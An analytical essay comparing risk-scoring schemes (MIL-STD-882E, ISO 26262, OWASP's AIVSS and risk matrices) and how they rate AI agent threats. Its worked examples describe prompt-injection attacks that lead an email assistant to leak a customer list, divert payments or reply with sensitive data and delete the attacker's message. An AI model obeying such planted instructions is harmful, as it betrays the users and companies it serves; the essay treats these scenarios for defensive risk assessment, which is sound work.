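Severity has four levels. Catastrophic harm includes a death or a loss of at least $10 million, and Critical harm includes permanent partial disability or a loss of at least $1 million. Marginal harm includes an injury that costs someone a day of work or a loss of at least $100,000. Anything smaller is Negligible. The table gives an index on which 1 is the strictest:

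| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For example, an error in software that steers an uncrewed supply truck could kill someone. If nothing can intervene in time, the index is 1, and the developers have to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test safety in depth. If a separate controller has to complete each command and there are redundant safeguards, the index is 2, and the developers can skip the code analysis.

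Adding the autonomy and severity ratings and dividing the totals into ranges could not reproduce this table. Autonomous software with Marginal severity and semi-autonomous software with Critical severity both add up to 4, but their indexes are 3 and 2 respectively. A lookup table can therefore encode judgements that a formula can't, but each cell records a decision without the reason for it. For example, moving from semi-autonomous to autonomous changes the index only for Critical harm, and a reader can't tell from the table why Marginal harm stays at 3.

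The index measures how much checking the software needs, and the standard states that the matrix "is not an assessment of risk". If developers skip the required work, they have to record the software's contribution to risk as High for an index of 1, Serious for 2, Medium for 3 and Low for 4.

The strict definition of category 3 is useful for AI agents because it excludes an email assistant with one inattentive approver, which lacks redundant safeguards. The top category is less helpful because it covers both an assistant whose log someone reads daily and one that nobody reviews. The required work also fits language models poorly. Their behaviour comes largely from training, so analysing the code would reveal little about how an assistant responds to a hostile email.

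The Department of Defense issued a change to MIL-STD-882E in September 2023. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, lists additions about civilian harm and minor edits, but no changes to the software tables. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that a new version, 882F, was one option. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a set of local safety rules dated 1 May, still refers to 882E.

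### Severity, exposure and controllability

The car-safety standard ISO 26262 combines three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D requiring the strictest safety measures. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), and exposure runs from E0 (so rare that engineers can ignore it) to E4 (common in normal driving). Controllability, which is based on whether an average driver could avoid the harm, runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

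The official table gives the same results as adding the ratings, except when one of them is zero. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that a total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals get no ASIL, and neither does any hazard with a zero for one of its ratings. The zero rule is an improvement on the email table, which gives the threat of overloading a reviewer a score of 3 even when there is no reviewer.

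The sudden stop on a motorway, for example, could kill someone (S3) in a common driving situation (E4). If a driver can usually override the car, an assessor might choose C2, for a total of 9 and ASIL C. Without a driver, the rating would be C3, for a total of 10 and ASIL D. Unlike the vehicle tables, ISO 26262 has no ratings for stealth, persistence or distorted goals that could lower the score.

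Removing the driver affects nearly every hazard. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, controllability generally rises to C3 at Level 3 and above on the car industry's automation scale, because the person inside may be unable to drive. The rating rises most for hazards that a driver could easily handle. A hazard rated S3 and E4 has no ASIL at C0 but has ASIL D at C3. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) points out that older vehicle parts then inherit stricter requirements than their designers planned for, which raises costs.

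Once every hazard is rated C3, controllability no longer distinguishes between them. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that the definition of controllability assumes an attentive driver and can't apply directly at Levels 4 and 5, where the car doesn't rely on a human to take over. It proposes rating the car's own ability to fall back to a safe state, and how well people outside the car can anticipate what it will do. For the motorway stop, the rating could depend on whether a backup system can bring the car to the hard shoulder and whether drivers behind it get any warning.

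A similar approach would work for the email assistant. When there is no longer a reviewer, the assessor can rate whatever else might stop the harm, such as a limit on outgoing messages or a bank's hold on large payments.

The exposure rating needs more care because lowering it from E4 to E1 can reduce a hazard from ASIL D to ASIL A. That reduction is unsafe if an attacker can choose when to attack.

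The catalogue entry *Road vehicles* (2018), from Germany's standards body DIN, lists the December 2018 edition of the part containing the hazard assessment as current. ISO has a draft of a new edition of the software part out for comment. The consultancy Omnex, in its *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), expects the third edition in the second quarter of 2028.

### Three threats under four rules

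To compare the rules directly, suppose the email assistant can also make payments. It sends routine replies by itself, but anything with an attachment or a payment has to pass two independent automatic checks and then get an employee's approval. The three threats and their ratings are invented:

- Junk mail draws pointless replies from the assistant. This happens all the time and costs little, but nothing stops the replies before they go out.
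- Hidden instructions make the assistant try to send out the customer list, which would cost the company $2 million.
- A forged message makes it try to send a $12 million supplier payment to a criminal.

Each threat has three ratings from 1 to 4. "Attempt" is how likely the assistant is to start the harmful action within a year, "impact" is how much harm the action does if it goes through, and "stopping" is how hard the action is to stop once started. Attempt and stopping are rated separately so that the approver's effect isn't counted twice. The override puts any threat with a 4 on any rating in the top tier. The lookup uses the 882E table, with impact as severity and stopping as the control category, and ignores the attempt rating.

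| Threat | Attempt, impact, stopping | Sum | Product | Average with override | 882E index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junk replies | 4, 1, 4 | 9 (first) | 16 (second) | 3.00, top tier (joint first) | 4 (third) |
| Leaked customer list | 3, 3, 2 | 8 (second) | 18 (first) | 2.67, lower tier (third) | 3 (second) |
| Diverted payment | 1, 4, 2 | 7 (third) | 8 (third) | 2.33, top tier (joint first) | 2 (first) |

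The four rules give four different orders. Addition puts the junk replies first because their two high ratings outweigh their trivial impact. Multiplication favours the leak because its ratings are more even. The override treats the junk replies and the $12 million payment alike because each has at least one rating of 4. The lookup puts the payment first because it leaves out how rarely anyone attempts such a payment.

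The right order depends on the numbers behind the ratings. Suppose the junk replies cost $20,000 a year, an attempted leak has a 30% chance of happening in a year, and the checks and the approver together stop nine in ten attempts at the leak and the payment. The expected loss from the leak is $60,000 a year. If an attempt rating of 1 means a 1% chance, the expected loss from the payment is $12,000 and multiplying gives the right order. If it means a 10% chance, the expected loss is $120,000 and the lookup gives the right order.

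If the company removes both the checks and the approver, the stopping rating rises to 4 for the leak and the payment. The leak ranks first by both sum (10) and product (36), but the payment now ties with the junk replies, with a sum of 9 and a product of 16. The override puts all three threats in the top tier. Only the lookup separates the payment from the junk replies, with indexes of 1 and 4 respectively. The payment's index would be 1 even if the chance of an attempt were one in a million.

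## Adding autonomy to a CVSS score: OWASP's AIVSS

AIVSS starts from a CVSS score and adds points for properties of the agent, whereas the rules in the last section combine ratings that an assessor makes from scratch. Huang (2026) announced the latest published version, 0.8, on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

OWASP explains the idea with SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on a database. In a passive reporting tool, the flaw might have a CVSS score of 8.0, which is High. If an agent with the same flaw can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor, OWASP considers the flaw Critical.

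*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) points out another limitation of CVSS 4.0, which scores only the fixed characteristics of an AI agent's add-ons. The score doesn't reflect how easily hostile instructions can hijack an add-on, or that two add-ons can be more dangerous together, for example when one reads private files and the other sends data out.

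### How CVSS 4.0 produces a score

The assessor fills in eleven base metrics. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), a comparison of four scoring systems, sorts the metrics into three groups: how hard the flaw is to exploit, how it affects the vulnerable system, and how it affects other systems connected to that one. Each of the two impact groups has separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

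CVSS 4.0 scores combinations of these metrics instead of adding up points for each one. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations, including optional metrics for threats and local conditions, into 270 groups. Experts compared examples from the groups, and FIRST used their answers to rank the groups by severity and give each one a score. A small adjustment then lowers the score of combinations that are milder than the worst in their group.

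A CVSS score is therefore closer to a position in an expert ranking than to a measurement of harm, but the AIVSS formula treats the distance between that score and 10 as a measured quantity.

OWASP accepts only CVSS 4.0 scores as inputs, since version 3.1 has a different set of metrics. Version 4.0 rates the impact on connected systems separately, which is particularly useful for agents because an attacker who takes over one agent can often reach others through it.

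### The ten amplification factors

Next, the assessor rates ten properties of the agent as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full).

| Factor | What earns a rating of 1 |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent commits actions in production or critical systems without human approval |
| Tools | It has broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud services or databases |
| Natural language | Prompts directly drive its planning and use of tools |
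| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Its behaviour varies a lot and its guardrails are weak |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it took an action |
| Persistence | Its memory lasts from one session to the next |
| Identity | It can take on different roles or cross between customers' systems while running |
| Multi-agent | It takes part in complex coordination with other agents |
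| Self-modification | It can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

The autonomy rating is 0 if a human is always in the loop, and 0.5 if the agent acts alone only in non-critical or sandboxed parts of the system. The email assistant gets a 0 when a person approves every action. It gets a 1 in the other two columns of the email table, because it sends replies to real people without approval. The daily log review changes neither this rating nor the opacity rating, which depends on whether the logs explain the agent's actions, not on whether anyone reads them.

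### From 2.1 to 7.1

Let $B$ be the CVSS base score, $F$ the sum of the ten factor ratings, $T$ a threat multiplier and $M$ a mitigation factor. The formula first calculates an uplift $U$ and then the final score $S$:

$$U = (10 - B) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T, \qquad S = (B + U) \times M$$

In OWASP's example of goal manipulation, an attacker uses prompt injection to change the goal of a long-running online assistant little by little, until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, because the attack is complex and does little damage to confidentiality or integrity. The assistant gets a 1 for natural language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification. It gets 0.5 for autonomy and 0 for the other three factors, so $F$ is 6.5. With the default values of $T = 0.97$ and $M = 1$, the calculation is:

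$$U = (10 - 2.1) \times 0.65 \times 0.97 = 4.98, \qquad S = 2.1 + 4.98 = 7.08$$

This rounds to 7.1, so a Low flaw becomes a High one.

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if there is no known exploit. OWASP sets the first two values close together because an attack on an agent is often ordinary text that needs no programming, and because attackers can use AI to turn a published description into a working attack. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't explain why an assessor who knows of no exploit should start from 0.97.

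This multiplier is also the only part of the formula that reflects whether anyone is attacking. It applies only to the uplift, so it has little effect on severe flaws. Without a known exploit, the goal-manipulation score would drop from 7.1 to 4.7. OWASP's example of tool misuse, which has a CVSS score of 9.4, would drop only from 9.9 to 9.7.

### What autonomy adds by itself

If the autonomy rating goes from 0 to 1 and nothing else changes, $F$ rises by 1. With the default multipliers, the score rises by:

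$$\Delta S = (10 - B) \times 0.1 \times 0.97 = 0.097\,(10 - B)$$

That is about 0.77 points for a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1, but only 0.06 for one with a score of 9.4. Autonomy therefore adds the least to the most severe flaws. *Recursive Governance* does the opposite, because it multiplies autonomy by impact.

OWASP's approach is practical because a flaw that already scores 9.4 has little room left on a scale that ends at 10. But a human approver is most valuable when the action would be disastrous, and in those cases requiring approval barely lowers the score.

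In another OWASP example, an agent controls a city's water treatment. Malware on a maintenance laptop feeds the agent false data, and the agent shuts off the water supply and starts decontamination. The CVSS score is 6.9 and the AIVSS score is 9.2. If a person had to approve every command, the AIVSS score would be 8.9. That would lower the rating from Critical to High, but the 0.3-point reduction is no larger than the reduction for giving the agent fully traceable logs.

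OWASP also publishes a matrix of the factors that matter most for each type of risk, and autonomy appears for six of the ten types. The formula gives every factor the same weight and doesn't use the matrix.

Suppose an outsider's hidden instructions make the email assistant send out a confidential attachment. If the attack is easy, needs no privileges and does serious damage only to confidentiality, CVSS 4.0 gives it 8.7. Suppose also that the assistant scores 1 each for natural language and persistence, and 0.5 each for tools, context, non-determinism and opacity. The AIVSS score is then 9.2 with a person approving every action and 9.3 without one. All three columns of the email table would be Critical, and the last two would be identical.

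An assessor could also account for the approver in the CVSS score, which has a metric for whether the attack requires action by someone other than the attacker. That would lower the CVSS score to about 7 and the AIVSS score to a little over 8. This reduction is more sensible, but almost all of it comes from CVSS, and the approver now lowers the score through two ratings.

### The mitigation label can outweigh everything else

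The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. Defences count as partial if they are incomplete, hard to enforce or untested against realistic attacks. They count as strong only if someone has validated them and they work consistently in real operation.

The score before mitigation can't exceed 10, so the highest possible score is 6.7 (Medium) with strong mitigation and 8.3 (High) with partial mitigation. A finding can't be Critical if the assessor judges its defences to be at least partial, whatever its eleven CVSS metrics and ten factor ratings. With strong mitigation, all ten of OWASP's examples would be Medium, with scores from 4.7 to 6.7.

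OWASP describes the CVSS score as a "baseline risk floor", but the mitigation factor multiplies the CVSS score too. The tool-misuse example has a CVSS score of 9.4 but an AIVSS score of 6.6 if its defences are strong.

OWASP sets the default at 1, the top of the range, because defences for agents are often incomplete, easy to bypass or unvalidated, so the assessor should have to show that they work. The lowest value is 0.67 because OWASP believes that no defence can remove all the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. It calls 0.67 a provisional figure agreed by the framework's designers, and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their defences work.

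The default is sensible, but the lower limit is harder to justify for threats that a company can rule out. If the email assistant loses the ability to send attachments, an attacker can no longer make it send one, yet the threat's score would fall by only a third. MAESTRO has the opposite problem, since its multiplier of 0 is right only if a defence works perfectly.

The assessor also has to decide how to count human approval. Counting it as an absence of autonomy lowers the water agent's score from 9.2 to 8.9. Counting it as a strong mitigation instead lowers the score to 6.1, and counting it as both lowers it to 5.9. Neither the rubric nor the mitigation table specifies which is correct, and the choice affects the score far more than most of the factor ratings.

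### Seven Critical scores out of ten

OWASP works through one example for each of its ten core risks. All of them use the default multipliers. Here they are in order of CVSS score:

| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS before rounding | Published AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 9.95 | 10.0, Critical |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.92 | 9.9, Critical |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.74 | 9.7, Critical |
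| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.71 | 9.7, Critical |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.29 | 9.3, Critical |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.35 | 9.4, Critical |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.16 | 9.2, Critical |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.86 | 8.9, High |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.26 | 8.3, High |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.08 | 7.1, High |

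The examples' scores span 7.3 points under CVSS, with three in the Critical band, and 2.9 points under AIVSS, with seven in the Critical band. Only identity impersonation and cascading failures swap ranks, although OWASP writes that amplification can "significantly reshuffle the rank order".

Rearranging the formula shows why. With the default multipliers, it becomes:

$$S = (1 - 0.097F)\,B + 0.097F \times 10$$

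This is a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10. When $F$ is 6.5, the CVSS score has a weight of 37% and 10 has a weight of 63%, so a one-point difference in CVSS changes the AIVSS score by only 0.37 points. Scores vary even less for an agent with a higher factor sum.

Large changes in order require large differences in the factor sums. For goal manipulation to overtake untraceability, for example, its factor sum would have to rise from 6.5 to 8.5. If a team rates one agent and keeps the factor ratings and the two multipliers the same for every flaw, AIVSS gives the same ranking as CVSS, with the scores closer together.

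It isn't clear whether teams should use the same ratings for every flaw. The rubric describes properties of the agent, such as whether it has long-term memory. But OWASP calls the uplift specific to each vulnerability, and its examples give a 0 to properties that play no part in the attack. The supply-chain example gets a 0 for natural language because the attack is in the code, even though the agent may well take instructions in plain language. Rating each flaw separately lets the ranking change, but the assessor has to judge how relevant each property is to each attack, and the rubric has no levels for relevance.

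The formula also inflates the scores of flaws that do no harm. CVSS gives such a flaw a 0, but AIVSS raises it to 6.3 (Medium) for an agent with a factor sum of 6.5, and to 9.2 (Critical) for an agent with a factor sum of 9.5.

This weakens one piece of OWASP's advice. When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of focusing on the flaw, because patching alone won't reduce the AIVSS score much. The arithmetic is correct, but if a patch removes the flaw, the finding should disappear from the list instead of staying there at 6.3. The formula isn't evidence for restricting the agent, though that may still be the better choice because it can protect against flaws nobody has found yet.

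### Ratings that don't follow the rubric

Several of the published factor ratings are hard to reconcile with their definitions. In the memory example, a disgruntled employee poisons the database that a public relations agent retrieves information from. OWASP gives the agent a 1 for self-modification, reasoning that it modifies its own knowledge through retrieval. But retrieval only reads the database, and the employee made the change. Under the rubric, a 1 is only for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code. Changing the rating to 0 lowers the score from 8.9 to 8.4.

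The goal-manipulation example also gets a 1 for self-modification, because the assistant updates its own goals. A 0.5 seems closer, since the rubric gives that rating to agents that can update only their own prompts or configuration. This change would lower the score from 7.1 to 6.7, moving OWASP's main example of amplification from High to Medium.

In the untraceability example, missing logs make an incident impossible to investigate. OWASP gives 0.5 for persistence because the gaps in the logs last until someone fixes the defect, but that describes a bug rather than the agent's memory. It gives another 0.5 for self-modification because the agent's behaviour varies between copies, which the non-determinism factor already covers. Without these two ratings, the score would be 7.8 instead of 8.3.

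The identity example has a different problem. In it, a criminal uses an AI system to impersonate somebody in a video call and extort a chief executive. The ratings for autonomy, tools and opacity describe the criminal's system, so the victim's company can't lower them or follow OWASP's advice to restrict the agent.

The most consequential error may be in the CVSS score for goal manipulation. OWASP chose "active" user interaction because the attacker has to hold a conversation with the assistant, but in CVSS, user interaction means action by someone other than the attacker. If nobody else has to do anything, the correct choice is "none", and the CVSS score rises from 2.1 to 6.3. With the same factor ratings, the AIVSS score becomes 8.6, and the uplift shrinks from 5.0 to 2.3. The same confusion affects the autonomy rating, which is only 0.5 because the attack needs "ongoing human interaction",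 even though that human is the attacker and not a safeguard.

Aviv and colleagues used stricter rules to score their payment threats. They counted non-determinism only if a decision by the language model helped the attack succeed, and self-modification only if the agent could change its own code, prompt, tools, model settings or policy while running. Rules like these would have excluded several of OWASP's ratings.

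### Connections that count twice

CVSS 4.0 already has ratings for damage to connected systems. OWASP tells assessors to base them on everything a compromised agent can reach through its tools, its delegated tasks and its communication with other agents. The tools and multi-agent factors then measure much of the same reach.

In the tool-misuse example, the CVSS ratings for connected systems are High because the agent has links to internal development tools. The agent also gets a 1 for tools because it can use the internal code tools, and a 1 for multi-agent because it connects to agents in the development process. This overlap with CVSS has little effect on the score, since each factor adds only 0.06 points when the CVSS score is 9.4. In the cascading-failures example, the CVSS score is 7.1, and the multi-agent factor adds 0.28 points for connections already included in that score.

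The water example is inconsistent in the other direction. Its CVSS ratings record no damage to connected systems, but it gets a 1 for the multi-agent factor because the agent coordinates with "downstream physical infrastructure systems". If the pumps are separate systems, shutting them down should count as damage to connected systems. If they are part of the agent's own system, coordinating with them is a poor reason for a high multi-agent rating.

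Still, this example is the best argument for some kind of uplift. A CVSS score of 6.9 rates cutting off a city's water as Medium, which few people would accept. The uplift moves it to Critical, although rating the physical harm itself would be a more direct fix.

### How OWASP wants people to read the scores

OWASP warns that equal differences between AIVSS scores don't represent equal differences in harm, and tells users not to average scores across findings. It also asks them to treat findings in the same band as equivalent, so 9.4 and 9.7 should have the same priority. By this rule, seven of the ten examples would be equally urgent. OWASP is working on a decision-tree method to use alongside the scores.

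OWASP says the difference between two scores does matter when it crosses a band boundary, as with 6.8 and 7.2. That makes the placement of the boundaries important, yet OWASP took them from CVSS "for cross-framework consistency" while warning that AIVSS and CVSS scores aren't directly comparable. If a company requires urgent repairs for every Critical flaw, switching to AIVSS could more than double its urgent work, as it would for these ten examples, even though the flaws are the same.

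The disclaimer adds that the scores depend on qualitative judgement and should be one of many inputs to risk management.

OWASP also surveyed its contributors in December 2025 about which of the ten risks were most severe. They ranked access control violations first, closely followed by critical systems interaction and goal manipulation, but AIVSS ranks goal manipulation last. The rankings differ partly because the contributors judged whole categories, while the AIVSS score for goal manipulation is based on one mild example in which an assistant gives inaccurate answers. Elsewhere in the same category, OWASP describes an email that makes an inbox agent reply with sensitive information and then delete the attacker's message. That attack would have a much higher CVSS score.

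OWASP treats the survey as outside validation, even though the respondents had helped to write the framework. It argues that the results support a "weighted, multi-factor scoring approach", but the ten factors have equal weights. According to OWASP, the survey shows that autonomy, limits on authority and links to real-world systems are the main drivers of perceived severity. If so, autonomy should probably count for more than the use of natural language.

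### The same threat under two versions

The payment study by Aviv and colleagues came out in August 2026, five months after version 0.8, but it uses version 0.5. OWASP had published that version as a draft for comment, hoping to turn it into version 1.0. Its formula takes a simple average before applying the two multipliers:

$$S = \frac{B + F}{2} \times T \times M$$

Versions 0.5 and 0.8 of AIVSS use the same factors, except that version 0.8 replaces the factor for goal-driven planning with one for natural language.

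Mandate replay, the reuse of an old payment authorisation, has a CVSS score of 8.9 in the study. Its factor sum is 4.0 with one shopping agent and 5.0 with several. The two formulas give very different results:

| Mandate replay | Factor sum | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 4.0 | 6.3, Medium | 9.3, Critical |
| Several agents | 5.0 | 6.7, Medium | 9.4, Critical |

The differing factor can't explain this, because moving its rating from 0.5 to 0 or 1 would change the version 0.8 scores by at most 0.1 after rounding.

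The main flaw in version 0.5 is that factors meant to amplify a score can lower it. Aviv and colleagues describe an attack that plants false information in a shopping agent's context before the user signs. Its CVSS score is 8.3 and its factor sum is 6.5, so its AIVSS score is 7.2. With the default multipliers, the AIVSS score is lower than the CVSS score unless the factor sum is at least 6% larger than the CVSS score. A vulnerability with a CVSS score of 8.9 in software with no agent properties would have an AIVSS score of 4.3.

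Version 0.8 fixes this, since without mitigation its score can't be lower than the CVSS score, but the fix also causes the compression described above. If the ten examples in version 0.8 were scored with the old formula and the same ratings, only one would be Critical, six would be High and three would be Medium. Their scores would range from 4.2 to 9.2, but five would be below their CVSS scores.

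The new formula also changes how much autonomy matters. In version 0.5, autonomy could add about half a point to any flaw's score. In version 0.8, it adds more than that to flaws with a CVSS score below 5 and less to the more serious flaws above 5. For mandate replay, it adds only 0.11 points.

Under version 0.8, every unmitigated payment threat with a CVSS score of 7 or more would be at least High, and a threat with 7.0 for both CVSS and the factor sum would go from Medium (6.8) to Critical (9.0). The payment study's eight raters agreed strongly on the old bands, but they may not agree as strongly on the new ones.

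Anyone who publishes an AIVSS score should include the AIVSS version, the CVSS metrics and the ten factor ratings so that readers can recalculate it. OWASP's guidance makes recording the inputs optional, but its template for machine-readable reports requires most of them, including all ten factor ratings. The template has a field for the agent's version but none for the AIVSS version, so for now the assessor has to put the AIVSS version in the notes.

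## What arithmetic on ranked categories can support

People chose the numbers behind both an AIVSS score of 7.1 and a total of 15 in the vehicle tables, although both look like measurements. Because the levels have only an order, numbering them 1, 3, 9 and 27 records the raters' judgements just as well as 1, 2, 3 and 4. If switching to another numbering that keeps the same order changes a conclusion, that conclusion comes from the choice of numbers rather than from the ratings.

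Suppose two threats each get four ratings, as in the vehicle tables:

| Ratings | Total with 1, 2, 3, 4 | Total with 1, 3, 9, 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, Medium, Medium, Medium | 10 | 36 |
| High, High, High, Medium | 11 | 30 |

Changing the numbers assigned to the ratings can reverse the order of the threats. Whoever picks the numbers also decides, usually without noticing, how many fairly bad ratings outweigh one terrible rating. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that nobody would multiply the words "high" and "moderate", yet people multiply 3 by 2 once the words have numbers.

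Eslami and Yu's rankings, however, would stay the same under any numbers that keep the levels in order, as long as all four ratings use the same numbers. The ratings within each cell differ by at most one level, so two cells with the same total always contain the same mix of levels, and a higher total always means a worse mix.

The size of each increase is another matter. Here is how much the score for memory poisoning rises when the car becomes autonomous, using the published ratings and three sets of numbers:

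| Agency | Manual to autonomous | With 1, 2, 3, 4 | With 1, 3, 9, 27 | With 1, 10, 15, 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | L L L L to M L L M | +2 | +4 | +18 |
| Medium | M M H M to H H H H | +3 | +18 | +15 |
| High | H H H H to C H C C | +3 | +54 | +6 |

The tables support the finding that autonomy raises severity, because the score rises with autonomy in every cell. But whether autonomy matters most for the agents with the most agency or those with the least depends entirely on the numbers assigned to the categories. A manufacturer therefore can't use these totals to find out where a human driver helps most.

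### Multiplying is more fragile than adding

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014), in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, show how little it takes to change a ranking based on multiplication. Their example, from the oil industry, rates three things that can go wrong while drilling a well. Some companies give the worst level the highest number, and others give it the lowest, so that a low score means a high priority. With six levels, the results are:

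| Outcome | Probability and loss | Worst level is 6 | Worst level is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40%, $1–5 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) |
| Loss of well control | 10%, $5–20 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) |
| Blowout | 5%, over $20 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) |

The blowout moves from last to first although nothing about the well has changed. With losses of $3 million, $12.5 million and $50 million, the figures that Thomas and colleagues use in a later test, the more common numbering reverses the order of the expected losses, which are $1.2 million, $1.25 million and $2.5 million.

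Adding the ratings would give the same ranking whether the scales run up or down, because reversing the numbers only reverses the order of the totals. Multiplication also depends on where the scale starts. *Recursive Governance* numbers autonomy from 1 to 5, but if it used 0 to 4, every agent with an approver would score zero for impact times autonomy, however much damage it could do.

Weights can't repair a product either. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, describes a US Army matrix as multiplying likelihood, weighted 0.4, by consequence, weighted 0.6. That would shrink every score to 0.24 of its old value and leave the ranking alone. (The scores printed in the matrix actually fit weighted addition. A likelihood of 5 and a consequence of 3 give 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8, which is the number in that cell.)

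Lookup tables such as the one in MIL-STD-882E avoid this problem because they don't calculate anything. The cell for autonomous software and Catastrophic harm has an index of 1 whatever numbers someone assigns to the labels. But the tables can still put risks in the wrong order.

### Cox's conditions for a risk matrix

A risk matrix is a lookup table with probability on one axis and impact on the other. It usually has green cells for low risks, red cells for high ones and yellow cells in between. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined how well the colours can agree with the actual risk, meaning probability times impact. A blog post, Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, explains the three conditions Cox proposed:

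- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a small increase in probability and impact can't take a threat straight from green to red.
- Consistent colouring: risks of the same size get the same colour, at least where red and green are concerned.

The last condition has to make an exception for yellow because no grid can satisfy it completely. A risk of 0.2 could come from a probability of 0.2 with an impact of 1, or 0.4 with 0.5, or 1 with 0.2. On a graph, these points lie on a downward-sloping curve, which cuts through cells because their borders are horizontal and vertical.

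This has some surprising consequences. A red cell can't share an edge with a green one, since a curve of equal risk through the middle of that edge would leave some larger risks on the green side and some smaller ones on the red side. There can't be a red cell at the lowest level of probability or impact either, because those levels include risks close to zero. A matrix that meets all three conditions needs at least three colours, and if it has three levels on each axis and exactly three colours, only one arrangement works:

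| Probability | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low | Green | Green | Green |

With four levels, there is again only one arrangement. The lowest row and column are green, the four cells in the worst corner are red, and the rest are yellow.

Multiplying ratings from 1 to 3 happens to reproduce the three-level arrangement, with products of 1–3 as green, 4–6 as yellow and 9 as red. Adding them can't, because 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 both equal 4 but need different colours. With four levels, multiplication fails too, because 1 × 4 and 2 × 2 both equal 4 but need different colours.

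Cox's arrangement rates a catastrophe green if its probability is at the lowest level, which many security teams would reject. MAESTRO rates a threat with Critical impact as High even when it is Unlikely. As a result, some smaller risks outrank larger ones. MAESTRO doesn't put numbers on its levels, but if each covered a quarter of a scale from 0 to 1, a threat with a probability of 0.01 and an impact of 0.8 would be High, with a risk of 0.008. A threat with a probability of 0.45 and an impact of 0.2 would be Low, even though its risk of 0.09 is about eleven times as large.

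I̶t isn't obvious that MAESTRO is wrong here.

Under Cox's conditions, a 1% chance of losing $10 million ranks as no worse than a certain loss of $100,000, but a company that would go bankrupt if it lost $10 million has good reason to rank that risk as worse. Wall argues that a risk score means little unless it reflects how the decision-maker feels about each outcome. A company can deliberately rank rare disasters first if it says so, but a matrix copied from a standard may reflect someone else's preferences.

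### Rank reversal

Even the arrangement that meets Cox's conditions gets some pairs in the wrong order. Divide probability and impact into three equal ranges, rate them from 1 to 3, and multiply:

| Threat | Probability | Impact | Actual risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.304 | 1 × 3 = 3, green |
| B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.123 | 2 × 2 = 4, yellow |

Threat A is about two and a half times as large as threat B but gets a lower score and a milder colour, mostly because its probability, 0.32, is just below the border at one third. Raising that probability to 0.34 would double A's score to 6.

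The conditions guarantee that two threats are ranked correctly only when one is red and the other green. If threats were spread evenly over the three-by-three grid, about 12% of pairs would have one of each. Cox estimates that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of random pairs, for example less than 10%.

Matrices do worst when likely threats tend to be mild and harmful ones tend to be rare. Take a matrix with two levels on each axis, divided at 0.5, and suppose that probability and impact always add to 0.75. A threat with a probability of 0.65 and an impact of 0.10 is Medium because one of its ratings is high, but its risk (probability times impact) is only 0.065. A threat with a probability of 0.40 and an impact of 0.35 is Low because neither rating is high, but its risk is 0.14. Under this assumption, the labels reverse the order of risk for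 every pair of Medium and Low threats, so a team would do better choosing between them at random.

*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested for this effect in Canadian data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more serious infections were much rarer (a rank correlation of −0.81), a pattern that should produce reversals. Yet the matrix ranked the real infections correctly by colour, although green alone covered a thousandfold range of risk. The researchers found reversals only after adding four cases generated from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them. Their test was fairly lenient, since they used wide logarithmic levels and calculated the "actual" risks partly from their own severity categories.

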